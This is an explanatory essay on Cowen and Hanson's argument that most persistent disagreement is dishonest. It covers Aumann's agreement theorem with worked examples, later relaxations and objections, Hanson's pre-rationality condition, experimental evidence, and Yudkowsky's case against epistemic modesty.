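# Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" and Hanson's case for epistemic modesty

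## Why would honest people with the same starting beliefs be unable to agree to disagree?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, economists at George Mason University, examine why people who know that they disagree on a matter of fact so rarely settle it. They tentatively conclude that most such disagreement is dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest when it comes mainly from people breaking the standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to, which is not the same as lying. They argue for epistemic modesty, the view that people should give their own judgment no extra weight merely because it is theirs. Their argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 about people who begin with the same beliefs and then learn different things.

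The paper's title changed more than once. Hanson announced the first draft, subtitled "Academic Disagreement as Self-Deception", in an email of April 27, 2001, *How You Do Not Tell the Truth* (Hanson 2001). The draft's abstract addressed the reader directly: "You academics disagree with each other constantly". A 2002 draft was titled "Disagreement as Self-Deception About Meta-Rationality", and the final version is dated August 18, 2004.

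The *Journal of Economic Methodology* most likely accepted "Are Disagreements Honest?" but never printed it. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), the philosopher Harvey Lederman listed the paper as forthcoming there, and George Mason University's staff page, *Robin D Hanson*, still lists it as "to appear" there. But Hanson's own CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, which includes citation counts from April 2022, dates the paper to 2004, names no journal, and marks it with a code for work that was neither peer reviewed nor edited. The Mercatus Center's October 2007 listing names no journal either.

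### The theorem

Cowen and Hanson explain the theorem with a story. John hears a noise, looks out of his window and sees a car speeding away. Mary hears the same noise and sees the same car from a nearby window. At first, John thinks the car was an old tan Ford, while Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They tell each other their opinions, revise them, and share the revised opinions. They may also share their reasons, but they don't have to.

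Suppose Mary and John glimpse the same car and form different opinions about it. If Mary takes John to be honest, and thinks he would believe what she believes if he had her information, his disagreement is a sign that he knows something she does not. She has no good reason to favor her own glimpse just because it was hers. If her eyesight is perfect and he is nearsighted, she may give her own glimpse more weight, but John should also favor hers. If they are unsure whose eyes are better, they can pool what they know about that as well.

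Stating this as a theorem requires a few definitions. A *state* is one complete way the world might be, including what each person in it has seen. A person's *information* is the set of states he or she cannot rule out. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person would assign to all possible states if he or she had no information, which is often a hypothetical condition. A *Bayesian* learns by ruling out the states that new information excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The *common prior* assumption is that people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, if two people watch something happen and see each other watching, it becomes common knowledge between them.

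In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. He published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics trivial once the framework was in place.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that John gives the event probability x and Mary gives it probability y. Take the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between them. John's possible information sets divide this set exactly into pieces. The event has a share x of the probability in each piece, so it has a share x of the probability in the whole set. Mary's information sets divide the same set into different pieces, and the event has a share y in each, so it likewise has a share y in the whole set. Because John and Mary have the same prior, these two shares are the same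 quantity, so x must equal y.

### Nine states

A small example shows the effect of talking. There are nine equally likely states, and the disputed claim (say, that the car is a Ford) is true only in states 3 and 4. John can tell whether the real state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Mary can tell whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. The real state is 1, so the car is not a Ford.

Before either speaks, John's probability is 1/3 and Mary's is 1/2, and each can work out the other's number. John knows that Mary must be in {1,2,3,4}. Mary cannot tell whether John is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but his number is 1/3 in both. However, Mary does not know that John knows her number. She cannot rule out state 4, in which John could not rule out state 5, where her number would be 0. This is enough for the disagreement to persist. Aumann made the same point with a four-state example.

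Now they announce their probabilities in turn.

1. John says 1/3. In states 7, 8 and 9 he would have said 0, so both now know that the state is one of 1 to 6.
2. Mary says 1/2. In states 5 and 6 she would have said 0, which leaves 1 to 4.
3. John says 1/3 again. In state 4 he would by now be certain and would have said 1, which leaves 1 to 3.
4. Mary says 1/3, and they agree.

Neither John nor Mary has described the car. At the third step John only repeats himself, but Mary still learns something, because he would not have done so in state 4.

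Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two people who take turns announcing their estimates will generally reach agreement, even when the estimates don't show how good the evidence behind them is. Sometimes they agree only after repeating the same conflicting numbers many times. Aumann imagines two people estimating the chance that a coin will land heads, each after some private tosses. Someone who has seen one head should say 2/3, as should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the speaker saw may reasonably give more weight to their own estimate. But each revised estimate carries a little more information about the tosses behind it, and the two continue until their estimates match.

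Two people can agree without reaching the best answer their combined information supports. In *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong post, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret. Each puts the chance that the dice match at 1/6 and knows the other does too, so they agree and have nothing further to announce. If they showed each other the dice, they would know whether they matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, and making the dice very slightly unfair removes this one. In the nine-state example, the two people reach 1/3, the same answer they would have reached by pooling all their information.

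### Disagreement that one can see coming

One objection is that real conversations do not end with everyone's final opinion as common knowledge, because people get tired or learn something new halfway through. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a version of the result that does not require reaching what he calls "the mythical end of a conversation". Given a common prior, no one can tell another person in which direction that person's future opinion will differ from the speaker's current one. This holds at any point in the conversation, even if new private information arrives in the meantime.

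After John first says "1/3", all they both know is that the state is one of 1 to 6. Mary will say 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, so the public forecast of her next number is 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3, the number John just gave. Privately, John knows the state is in {1,2,3}, so he expects her to say 1/2. But suppose he announces that her number will be higher than his. In {4,5,6} he would have expected her to say 1/6 on average, which is lower, so Mary can infer from the announcement that the state is in {1,2,3}. She then says 1/3, the same number he gave, so announcing the forecast has made it false.

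The general proof uses the same arithmetic. Over the states that are common knowledge, the gaps between John's own estimate and his forecast of Mary's must average zero. Here they are +1/6 and −1/6. If it were common knowledge that the gap is never negative, every gap would have to be zero, because non-negative numbers can average zero only if they are all zero.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates how strange this is with an example in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect him to move to 90%, whereas a polite friend might move only to 10% or 15%. Bob may end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but her average forecast of his new estimate should be 90%.

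Real people do not behave this way. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary says three, Mary can safely bet that John's next estimate will be above three. Cowen and Hanson think human disagreements are normally foreseeable in this sense, so that a person can announce the direction of the disagreement in advance and still expect it to persist. They cite laboratory experiments with the same pattern. Merely finding two people who differ would be a weak test of the theorem, since they might not have finished talking.

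Disagreement is harder to excuse when both people can predict its direction, because Hanson's result also applies in mid-conversation. He concedes, though, that testing it would be "far from easy".

### What can be relaxed

The theorem's conditions never hold literally, because nobody is a perfect Bayesian or has an endless chain of certain knowledge about anyone else. Cowen and Hanson therefore collect results showing that weaker conditions lead to much the same conclusion. For instance, John and Mary do not need to know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge that John's estimate of the car's age is at least as high as Mary's, their estimates must be equal.

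The assumption of common knowledge can be weakened to *common belief*, in which people are fairly sure of each other's opinions, fairly sure that the other is fairly sure, and so on. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that the surer people are, the less their opinions can differ. This is because a probability is a weighted average. If Mary sees a 5% chance that John is joking or that she misheard him, her estimate is 95% of what she would think if he were serious and she had heard him correctly, plus 5% of what she would think otherwise. That 5% can move her estimate by at most five percentage points, so small doubts about honesty or language cannot support a large disagreement.

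John and Mary don't have to be free of bias, either. Cowen and Hanson compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive who approves its official statements. The executive treats the employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their bias. These corrections are often wrong, but the executive gives the reports no extra weight for coming from inside the company. Two people with a "rational core" of this kind should not knowingly disagree, but only if each is aware that the other has one. The weighted-average argument covers small doubts about the other person's rational core, but not serious ones.

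Limited computing power is the hardest case, because two people with the same information may reach different answers by making different mistakes. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but cannot manage the calculations. He proved that if their estimates pass certain easily computed consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a topic only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error, meaning roughly how far off someone's estimates tend to be across all possible states of the world. That average is the same in every state, so private information cannot explain a disagreement about it. Limited agents may still disagree, but their disagreement about the topic then rests on a disagreement about who makes the bigger mistakes.

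### How much talk agreement takes

Aaronson refuted his own initial conjecture that people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. He showed that if two Bayesians with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, 1/(δε²) messages are always enough to bring those estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, no matter how much the two people know. That is a thousand messages when ε and δ are both 0.1, and a million when both are 0.01.

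The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates. As long as the two people's estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises that average by more than δε², and the average can never exceed 1. Because an estimate can have infinitely many digits, Aaronson also gave a version with two-bit messages meaning "high", "low" or "medium". The number of messages grows in the same way, but the constant he proved is about three thousand times larger, and he did not try to reduce it. So a thousand and a million are the right scale for messages that carry full estimates, and the guaranteed totals in bits are higher.

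Agreeing takes little conversation, then, but it may take a lot of computation. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate Bayesians so well that no one could tell the difference, and its running time does not depend on how much they know. But the running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression that equals a billion when ε and δ are 0.1, and he calls the procedure impractical. Also, the probability in "with probability at least 1 − δ" is the one the two people themselves assign, so the result shows that both expect to agree when they start talking. Aaronson remarks that adversaries in real life do not expect this.

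### Lederman's objection

Lederman accepts the common prior but argues that people who share one can still agree to disagree. Aumann's proof relies on assumptions that he leaves out of his statement of the theorem. The most important is that the two people have common knowledge of *which* prior they share, and Lederman rejects it. The usual reason for believing in common priors is that rational people with the same evidence would believe the same things. Even if they would, they may not know what those beliefs would be, let alone have common knowledge of them.

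One of his examples has six states and two agents, Evens and Odds, who consider whether the state is an even number. Evens always treats the six states as equally likely and can tell only which of the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} the state is in, so her probability is always 1/2. Odds can tell only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. In the first three states he has the same prior as Evens, and his probability is 1/3. In the other three he has a different prior, which makes state 5 four times as likely as any other state, and his probability is again 1/3. If the real state is 1, the two share a prior, both reason correctly, and it is common knowledge that she says 1/2 and he says 1/3, yet neither has any reason to change their estimate. Their shared prior is not common knowledge, because Odds cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where their priors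 differ.

In a second example, the two still disagree when it is common knowledge that they share a prior, but not which one. Lederman adds that no finite number of layers of knowledge ("she knows that he knows that she knows") is enough to restore the theorem. He builds further cases by dropping common knowledge of three other things: that both update in the Bayesian way, that both know what they know, and that neither has taken in anything false.

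The relaxed results answer part of this. Doubt about which prior is shared can count as one more confounding factor, like the chance of having misheard, so if the doubt is small at every level, the disagreement must be small too. In the example of Evens and Odds, the doubt is large, because in state 3 Evens would think it as likely as not that Odds had the other prior. The relaxed results don't cover doubts that large, and neither does the 2002 theorem, which also assumes one fixed prior. Cowen and Hanson would reply that priors are common knowledge among Bayesians by definition, because any uncertainty about them belongs in the description of the states. That settles the matter for their formal notion of a prior, but not for Lederman's, on which a prior may be a person's disposition to respond to evidence, and people can be quite ignorant of such dispositions, even their own.

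Lederman has shown that persistent disagreement does not by itself prove that people's priors differ. His result leaves open whether uncertainty about priors causes most actual arguments, and he grants that his small examples feel artificial.

### The common prior

If the priors differ, no such ingenuity is necessary. In the nine-state example, Mary's prior might make state 3 twice as likely as either state 1 or state 2, while John's still makes all three equally likely. If both learn that the state is 1, 2 or 3, John's probability for the Ford is 1/3 and Mary's is 1/2. They have the same information and know it, so neither can learn anything from the other's number, and they can disagree forever without either making a mistake in reasoning.

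Aumann saw that his theorem could count against common priors, since some people clearly respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic bias. Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty depends on which differences in priors people are willing to accept in others. They do not try to settle which differences are rational.

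## Why do Cowen and Hanson call most disagreement dishonest?

Theorists are deeply divided over which priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson instead ask whether people who disagree meet the standards of rationality they apply to others. This question is easier because answering it requires only looking at what people criticize in one another, not a theory of priors.

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when it comes mainly from breaking those standards. In everyday terms, "hypocritical" is closer to what they mean, and they also use that word.

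Cowen and Hanson rejected two simpler explanations of disagreement. One is that people lie about their opinions. But people usually have a strong impression that they mean what they say, and it is hard to see how so many could be wrong about that. The other is that people don't know the theory of disagreement, which is complicated and fairly new. If that were the reason, teaching the theory should end most disagreements, yet people who have learned it still disagree, even with each other.

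Under the definition, a person can disagree with others any number of times without being dishonest. If he thinks it perfectly rational to trust himself without evidence, and never criticizes others for doing the same, he doesn't violate his own standards.

### The argument

Cowen and Hanson offer the argument as a working hypothesis. In outline:

1. People disagree persistently about matters of fact, and they can foresee the direction of the disagreement.
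2. A self-favoring prior (a starting belief, held without evidence, that one reasons better than other people) would produce such disagreements when combined with random influences on belief.
3. People criticize others for holding beliefs that flatter the believer without good reason.
4. So people who disagree in this way are mostly breaking a standard that they hold others to.
5. They rarely notice, because they deceive themselves about where their confidence comes from.

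A self-favoring prior could be enough to explain disagreement on many topics. People can form detailed opinions on far more topics than human DNA has bits, so nobody can inherit a separate starting opinion on each. But genes could encode a general belief that one is better informed and less biased than others. A person's opinion on each topic would then depend on chance influences, such as their mood, the way someone first framed the subject, or whichever other beliefs came to mind.

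Suppose John and Mary read the same report on a new bridge. John is in a good mood and puts the chance that it will open on time at 80%, while Mary says 40%. They share all their reasons and admit that their first impressions were partly accidental. If they weighted the two impressions equally, both would now say 60%. But if each gives their own impression two-thirds of the weight, John says 67% and Mary says 53%. They still disagree with nothing left to tell each other, and a prior that favors their own impressions will produce a new disagreement on the next topic.

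Cowen and Hanson cite common complaints as evidence of the standard people uphold. People object when a judge hears a case in which he has a stake, when a school administrator favors his own son for an award, or when a manager trusts his own judgment on an engineering question over that of better-qualified subordinates. The critics usually accept that the man is sincere but complain that he believes what suits him without sufficient reason.

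But in each of these cases the critics have a specific reason to be suspicious, such as kinship or the subordinates' better qualifications. A person can object to all three and still see nothing wrong with leaning slightly toward his own view when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Cowen and Hanson infer the general standard from such examples and cite no study of whether people hold it, so this is the least secure step in their argument.

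Cowen and Hanson use self-deception to explain why people break the standard so cheerfully. Someone who has contradicted himself is usually embarrassed when others point it out, and often corrects himself. But if they tell him that he disagrees only because he overrates himself, he can mention a project that went well, or blame the other person. Overrating oneself can also be useful. A salesman is more persuasive if he thinks he likes the product for its features and not because it is his. Many academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or risk paralyzing self-doubt.

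Cowen and Hanson think disagreement has a deeper cause than self-deception, because academics who accept that disagreement is irrational still disagree. They conclude that most people, deep down, accept that they are not truth-seekers. Their evidence is informal observation, and people who wanted the truth but could not work out how much to concede would behave in much the same way.

### Who "I" happen to be

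The problem with self-favoring priors is that they can be consistent in one sense and still leave two people disagreeing about who reasons better. Suppose John's prior gives a 70% chance that John reasons better than Mary if he is John, but only a 30% chance if he is Mary, and Mary's prior gives the same chances. They agree on what Mary would think, whoever "is" Mary, but John thinks he probably reasons better and Mary thinks she probably does.

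Cowen and Hanson object that such priors violate *indexical independence*. Indexical facts are facts such as who or where "I" am. A list of John's and Mary's IQs, education and experience contains none. If the list is full enough, learning which of the two is "me" should not help anyone predict which of them is right. John's two numbers should therefore be the same, but they are 70% and 30%.

There are exceptions. For example, if a man with amnesia still knows that he is very smart, he learns that John is very smart when he discovers that he is John. But he already had information about himself, and a prior describes what someone would believe without any.

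### How far may priors differ?

At one extreme, John Harsanyi and Aumann held that rational people cannot have different priors, because differences in belief should come only from differences in information. Cowen and Hanson illustrate the appeal of this view with jurors. It would be disturbing if two honest jurors reached different verdicts because of personal traits unrelated to the crime.

On the view at the other extreme, a prior is like a taste. An observer infers it from a person's choices, and no prior is more rational than another. But evidence almost never settles a question completely, so if any prior is allowed, almost any belief is too. Anyone who wants to call some beliefs irrational must rule out some priors.

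The economists Faruk Gul and Stephen Morris doubted the case for common priors, but that doubt does not commit them to accepting every prior. One of Morris's arguments concerns games with several stable outcomes, each with its own expectations about what people will do. Cowen and Hanson reply that within any one outcome, the players all expect the same thing.

Most people take a middle position, expecting one person to keep the same prior from day to day but allowing different people to start with different ones. This distinction is hard to justify. If a person's later self must share the earlier self's prior because the earlier self directly caused the later one, the same reasoning could require children to share their parents' priors. Since all humans have common ancestors, it could then require everyone to share the same prior.

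### Where priors come from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson asked whether differing priors are rational, a question the joint paper had set aside. A prior must have come from somewhere, and some origins seem to discredit it. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he gives the example of someone who put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. If you learned of this, you would probably want to reverse the change.

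In standard models, each person's prior is the same in every possible state, so nobody can wonder how likely they were to get a different one. Hanson therefore built a larger model in which each state specifies both what the world is like and who has which prior. A person's *pre-prior* is the set of probabilities they assign to these states. It represents their counterfactual beliefs about how they and others came to have their priors.

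He then required a person's prior to fit their pre-prior. This is the *pre-rationality condition*. In symbols, for person i and any event E,

q_i(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

Here q_i is the person's pre-prior, and p₁ to p_N are the priors that nature gave to everyone. If I start from my pre-prior and then learn who received which prior, I should give E the probability my own prior gives it. Only my own prior appears on the right-hand side, so once I know it, learning anyone else's prior shouldn't change the probability I give E.

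Hanson's main example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open (and infinite) or closed (and finite). Call them Ada and Ben, and say that Ada's prior gives an open universe a probability of 0.7 and Ben's gives it 0.3. The condition requires two things of Ada's pre-prior:

- Given the priors that she and Ben actually received, the probability of an open universe is 0.7.
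- Given that nature had swapped their priors, it is 0.3.

Now suppose Ada also believes that nature was just as likely to have swapped the priors, whether the universe is open or closed. Then learning who got which prior gives her no evidence about which it is, so the two probabilities must be equal. That would make 0.7 equal to 0.3, so Ada has to give up the condition, her belief about the swap, or the difference between her prior and Ben's.

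If Ada keeps the condition and the 0.7, she must believe that her prior depended on the universe. If she also thinks that these two assignments were the only possible ones and equally likely overall, she must think she had a 70% chance of getting the prior that favors an open universe if the universe is open, and a 30% chance if it is closed. Ben must think the same about himself. They can't both be right, because if Ada had a 70% chance in an open universe, Ben had only a 30% chance. They therefore disagree about the origin of their priors as well as the size of the universe, which explains the paper's title.

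Ordinary biology supports neither of them. If a gene made people optimistic, siblings would inherit it by chance, whether or not optimism was warranted. Hanson thinks much the same is true of culture. Some children may be better at getting information from the adults they copy, but that gives them different information, not different priors. He concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

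Even if this argument succeeds, it does not by itself show that disagreement is dishonest in the paper's sense. That would require people to hold each other to the pre-rationality condition, which hardly anyone has heard of. The argument does support the intuition that an accident of birth is a poor reason to trust oneself over others.

### Might my other self simply be wrong?

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later blog post, discusses an objection by Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about the 2006 paper. In the objection, a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Pre-rationality requires the robot to treat the programmer's flip as evidence about those other coins. If the robot knows that the flips are independent, neither prior can satisfy this requirement.

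Dai concluded from this that the condition assumes a rational creator. The robot with the 2/3 prior might instead reason that if the flip had gone the other way, it would have believed 1/3 and been wrong. People often think like this. Someone who grew up outside a cult can believe that he would have had foolish beliefs if he had grown up inside it, without taking this as a reason to doubt his actual beliefs.

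Hanson replied that the condition is about taking account of what one knows about how one was made, and has little to do with whether one's creator was rational. He accepted that someone who thinks "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational by his definition. His target was disagreement among sane people who all believe the others are sane too.

This answer works better for Ada and Ben than for the cult. The man outside the cult can explain why an upbringing there would lead to error, and his explanation holds regardless of which upbringing he had. The robot has no such explanation, because only a coin flip separates it from its other self. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot's position, even if it breaks no law of probability.

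Dai also complained that the condition does not tell the robot how to become pre-rational. Hanson's remarks on genes suggest that people should discard individual quirks and move toward the average of the species. For the robot, the average of its two possible priors is 1/2. One commenter on the post doubted that averaging helps if the priors are worthless. Suppose everyone rolls a die for each claim and takes a tenth of the result as their prior. The average prior is 0.35, which is no better informed than any single roll. Another commenter replied that averaging still removes the random variation. Here, it lowers the expected squared error by about 0.03, whether or not the claim is true.

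That is a modest gain, and it gives no general procedure. Hanson thought a general procedure was too much to ask for, and saw himself as adding one constraint to a list that others would extend. Dai also worried that the same reasoning would require people to average out their inherited values. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, which stays the same whoever holds them, while values are about the person who has them. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* leaves open why a condition on pre-priors should bind people who have no pre-priors.

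### The evidence

Cowen and Hanson rely mostly on surveys for the claim that people overrate themselves. In one, which they take from a book by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, from 1973, almost half of the sociologists who responded expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

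Nearly all the professors could be right if a few terrible colleagues pull down the average, or if each professor judges by what he does best. Many of the sociologists must be wrong, because half of a profession can't be in its top ten. But neither survey shows that the respondents would have rated themselves so highly without evidence, as a self-favoring prior requires. They may have misread evidence, such as praise from polite colleagues. The surveys also don't show that self-regard causes disagreements about anything else.

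Cowen and Hanson cite only one laboratory study as evidence of foreseeable disagreement, an unpublished 2004 manuscript by Hanson and William Nelson titled "An Experimental Test of Agreeing to Disagree". Cowen and Hanson report neither its design nor its numbers, so it is weak evidence. Hanson's publication list omits the manuscript, but he still wrote in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that people clearly foresee their disagreements in the lab.

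A published experiment comes closer to testing the theory. The economists Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, asked 48 undergraduates, in groups of six, to bet on which of four urns the experimenters had picked. The urns differed in two ways:

| Urn | Red and green balls | Black and white balls | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mostly green | mostly white | 1 |
| B | mostly red | mostly black | 1 |
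| C | mostly green | mostly black | 2 |
| D | mostly red | mostly white | 2 |

"Mostly" means three balls out of four. Participants knew all this and knew that the four urns were equally likely, so they shared a prior about the urns. They bet only on the group. Each participant first saw one private draw of a red or green ball, which on its own gave no information about the group. Then everyone saw 14 public draws.

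In half of the trials, all the public draws were black or white. Suppose these draws make it nearly certain that the urn is mostly black, which leaves B and C. Someone who privately saw a red ball should now give Group 1 a 75% chance, while someone who saw a green ball should give it 25%. The same public evidence has moved their estimates apart, although neither person is biased and they started with the same prior. Participants' bets did diverge in these trials. In the other trials, the public draws also included red and green balls, and disagreement tended to fade.

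This is a rival explanation of how disagreements arise and grow, but it does not explain why they persist once people know each other's opinions. To study this, Andreoni and Mylovanov added a final round in which they showed participants the total bets everyone had placed so far and let them bet again. If the participants were all rational and knew this about each other, they should now have agreed.

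Participants still disagreed in 9 of the 24 trials. In 16 of 144 cases, a participant bet against the group that most earlier bets had favored, although the majority was right in 21 of the 24 trials. Such bets became more common with experience, rising from two in the first set of trials to nine in the third. Andreoni and Mylovanov also estimated how strongly earlier bets affected the final ones. A participant's own earlier bets had a weight of 0.039 and other participants' bets had 0.015, although the two weights should have been equal.

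Most of this gap came from about a fifth of the participants. They favored one group after the first private draw, when they had no reason to, and later gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of other people's. The rest gave their own bets about 50% more weight than other people's, a difference that was not statistically significant. So if these students had self-favoring priors, the effect was strong in a minority and uncertain in everyone else, but Cowen and Hanson need it to be common.

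Andreoni and Mylovanov cite two other studies that find people give their own information too much weight. One is Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of experiments in which people can learn from others' choices. Participants weighted their own information about twice as heavily as other people's, though both deserved equal weight, and a significant share of them lost money as a result. This is close to ignoring good advice, except that participants saw only what others chose, without an explanation. The other study found that financial analysts rely too much on private information in their forecasts.

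In *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023) had participants update their beliefs in response to a series of public signals, and found that those with higher cognitive ability perceived less disagreement with others. Cowen and Hanson had assumed that intelligent people disagree as much as anyone. Both claims can be true, since people may misjudge how much they disagree.

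None of these experiments isolates a self-favoring prior. Andreoni and Mylovanov gave everyone the same prior about the urns but could not control what participants believed about each other's reasoning. They blame the lasting disagreement on excessive skepticism about other people's decisions. Such skepticism could come from a self-favoring prior, from experience of other people's mistakes, or from not realizing how much a bet reveals.

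Hanson drew a kinder conclusion about most of the participants. In a blog post, *Disagreement Experiment*, he argued that the careful majority were roughly right to discount a pool that included bets from the error-prone fifth. The problem was that the error-prone participants didn't realize they were error-prone. He wondered what would happen if the experimenters removed them and told everyone else. If the remaining participants then weighted all bets equally, their earlier caution would look reasonable. If they still favored their own, a self-favoring prior would be a more likely explanation, though they might still be underestimating how much they could learn from other people's bets.

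## When does Hanson think you may trust your own judgment over others'?

Cowen and Hanson call people *meta-rational* if they are honest truth-seekers, have no self-favoring prior, and form opinions as if they understood the theory of disagreement. Two such people could knowingly differ over values, or over facts on which their genes gave them different attitudes that favor neither of them. But they should not disagree merely because each trusts himself more. A meta-rational person might be justified in disagreeing with people who are not meta-rational, so it matters how likely anyone is to be meta-rational.

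### How many meta-rational people could there be?

People would disagree constantly even if exactly one person were meta-rational, because that person would have no other meta-rational person to agree with. If there are more, some of them should have found each other. Suppose N people each have C long conversations with random partners. Each conversation takes two people, so there are CN/2 conversations. If a fraction f of people are meta-rational, both partners are meta-rational in a fraction f² of the conversations. On average, f²CN/2 pairs should therefore have stopped disagreeing dishonestly.

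Cowen and Hanson work out two cases. In both, one person in ten thousand is meta-rational, so one conversation in 100 million brings two of them together. Two billion people with 100 conversations each have 100 billion conversations, which gives 1,000 pairs. Two million academics with 1,000 conversations each have a billion, which gives 10. Because the formula squares f, the result depends heavily on the assumed share:

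| Share who are meta-rational | Pairs among two billion people | Pairs among two million academics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps in cult-like or fan-like relationships, where the agreement has a more obvious explanation. They conclude that only a tiny percentage of people can be meta-rational. The absence of known pairs is good evidence against a share of 1 in 100, but much weaker evidence against 1 in 10,000, because two economists could easily fail to notice ten pairs among two million academics.

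Above all, the estimate assumes that meta-rational people can recognize one another. Cowen and Hanson expect two such people to do so through conversation, since neither should be able to predict which way the other's opinion will move. But this pattern is only guaranteed once each knows the other is meta-rational. Until then, a meta-rational person talking to a stranger who seems stubborn has some reason to keep his own opinion, and so may seem stubborn himself. If he behaves like everyone else at this stage, there could be many meta-rational people but no agreeing pairs.

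Even that would not entitle anyone to feel confident, because Cowen and Hanson doubt that people can see signs of their own meta-rationality that others can't.

### Who is fooling himself?

Someone who still hopes to be meta-rational has to judge how sure he can be that he is currently more of a truth-seeker than the person he disagrees with. Being smarter or better informed does not settle this. Suppose Mary knows far more about cars than John does. If John were meta-rational, he would account for this by moving toward her opinion. If they still disagree, the gap in knowledge can't be the whole explanation. At least one of them isn't listening properly, and Mary's expertise matters only as a clue to which one.

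Nobody can avoid the problem by agreeing with everyone, because other people disagree among themselves. Taking a middle position doesn't avoid it either, because people can disagree about where the middle is. Cowen and Hanson instead suggest looking for signs of self-deception, and disagreeing only with people who show them more strongly than you do. The signs that people commonly suggest include:

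- self-interest and emotional arousal
- stupidity, or ignorance of common biases
- informal analysis, or an inability to explain one's reasons
- unwillingness to consider opposing arguments

Cowen and Hanson also cite psychological findings, including evidence that people evaluate an action less honestly after they have chosen it than before. Self-deceivers also tend to have higher self-esteem and less depression.

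Cowen and Hanson want researchers to verify the signs before anyone relies on them. Even verified signs would be easy to abuse, since a self-deceiver could emphasize whichever ones favored him in each dispute. Cowen and Hanson admit they have no general recipe, and hope only to make readers a little warier of their own judgment.

Hanson tried to follow this advice. In a comment that Cowen quoted in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), he wrote that he tries to disagree about facts "reluctantly if at all", but he did not apply this to style or personal values. He also came to doubt that knowing about biases protects people from them. Hanson (2008) argued in *In bias, meta is max* that this knowledge makes people more ready to blame disagreements on others' biases. The review he quoted supports the narrower claim that people exaggerate bias in others and deny it in themselves.

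In January 2009, Hanson offered a new explanation in the post "Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias", which Arjun Panickssery reproduces in the collection *Our Thinking*. It draws on the finding by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope that people think about nearby things in concrete detail and about distant things in the abstract. Hanson proposed that we explain our own opinions by our arguments and evidence, and other people's by stable traits such as their background or interests. An educated man who values education can dismiss an uneducated critic as belittling what the critic lacks, without suspecting himself of merely praising what he has. He knows in general that his interests could bias him, so he assumes he has corrected for this, when he has hardly done so.

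This explanation is more forgiving than the joint paper's, because people can make this mistake while sincerely wanting the truth. But Hanson revised it in July 2010, in *Others' Views Are Detail*, after reading about four new studies. When participants thought concretely about topics such as organ donation or euthanasia, their opinions shifted with a stranger's. When they thought abstractly, they kept to the values they had reported earlier. Hanson tentatively suggested that other people's views are a detail, which we notice when we think concretely about a topic. The studies measured attitudes toward policies, so they are only indirect evidence about disputes over facts.

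### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used to blog with Hanson and helped found the research institute MIRI, attacked modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Hanson notes in his review, *Why Be Contrarian?* (November 2017), that Yudkowsky accepts the underlying theory that if two trusted peers fully understand each other and still disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Yudkowsky has learned to avoid disagreeing with two colleagues whose judgment he especially respects. But he doesn't think most other people meet the theory's conditions.

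Modest people reason that most of those who think they have unusually good judgment are wrong, so if they think this about themselves, they are probably wrong too. Yudkowsky replies that this ignores evidence, and that a Bayesian should use everything he knows. If he has studied probability theory, practiced giving up bad investments and compared his judgments with what happened, he should estimate his accuracy from all of that, not just from his high opinion of himself.

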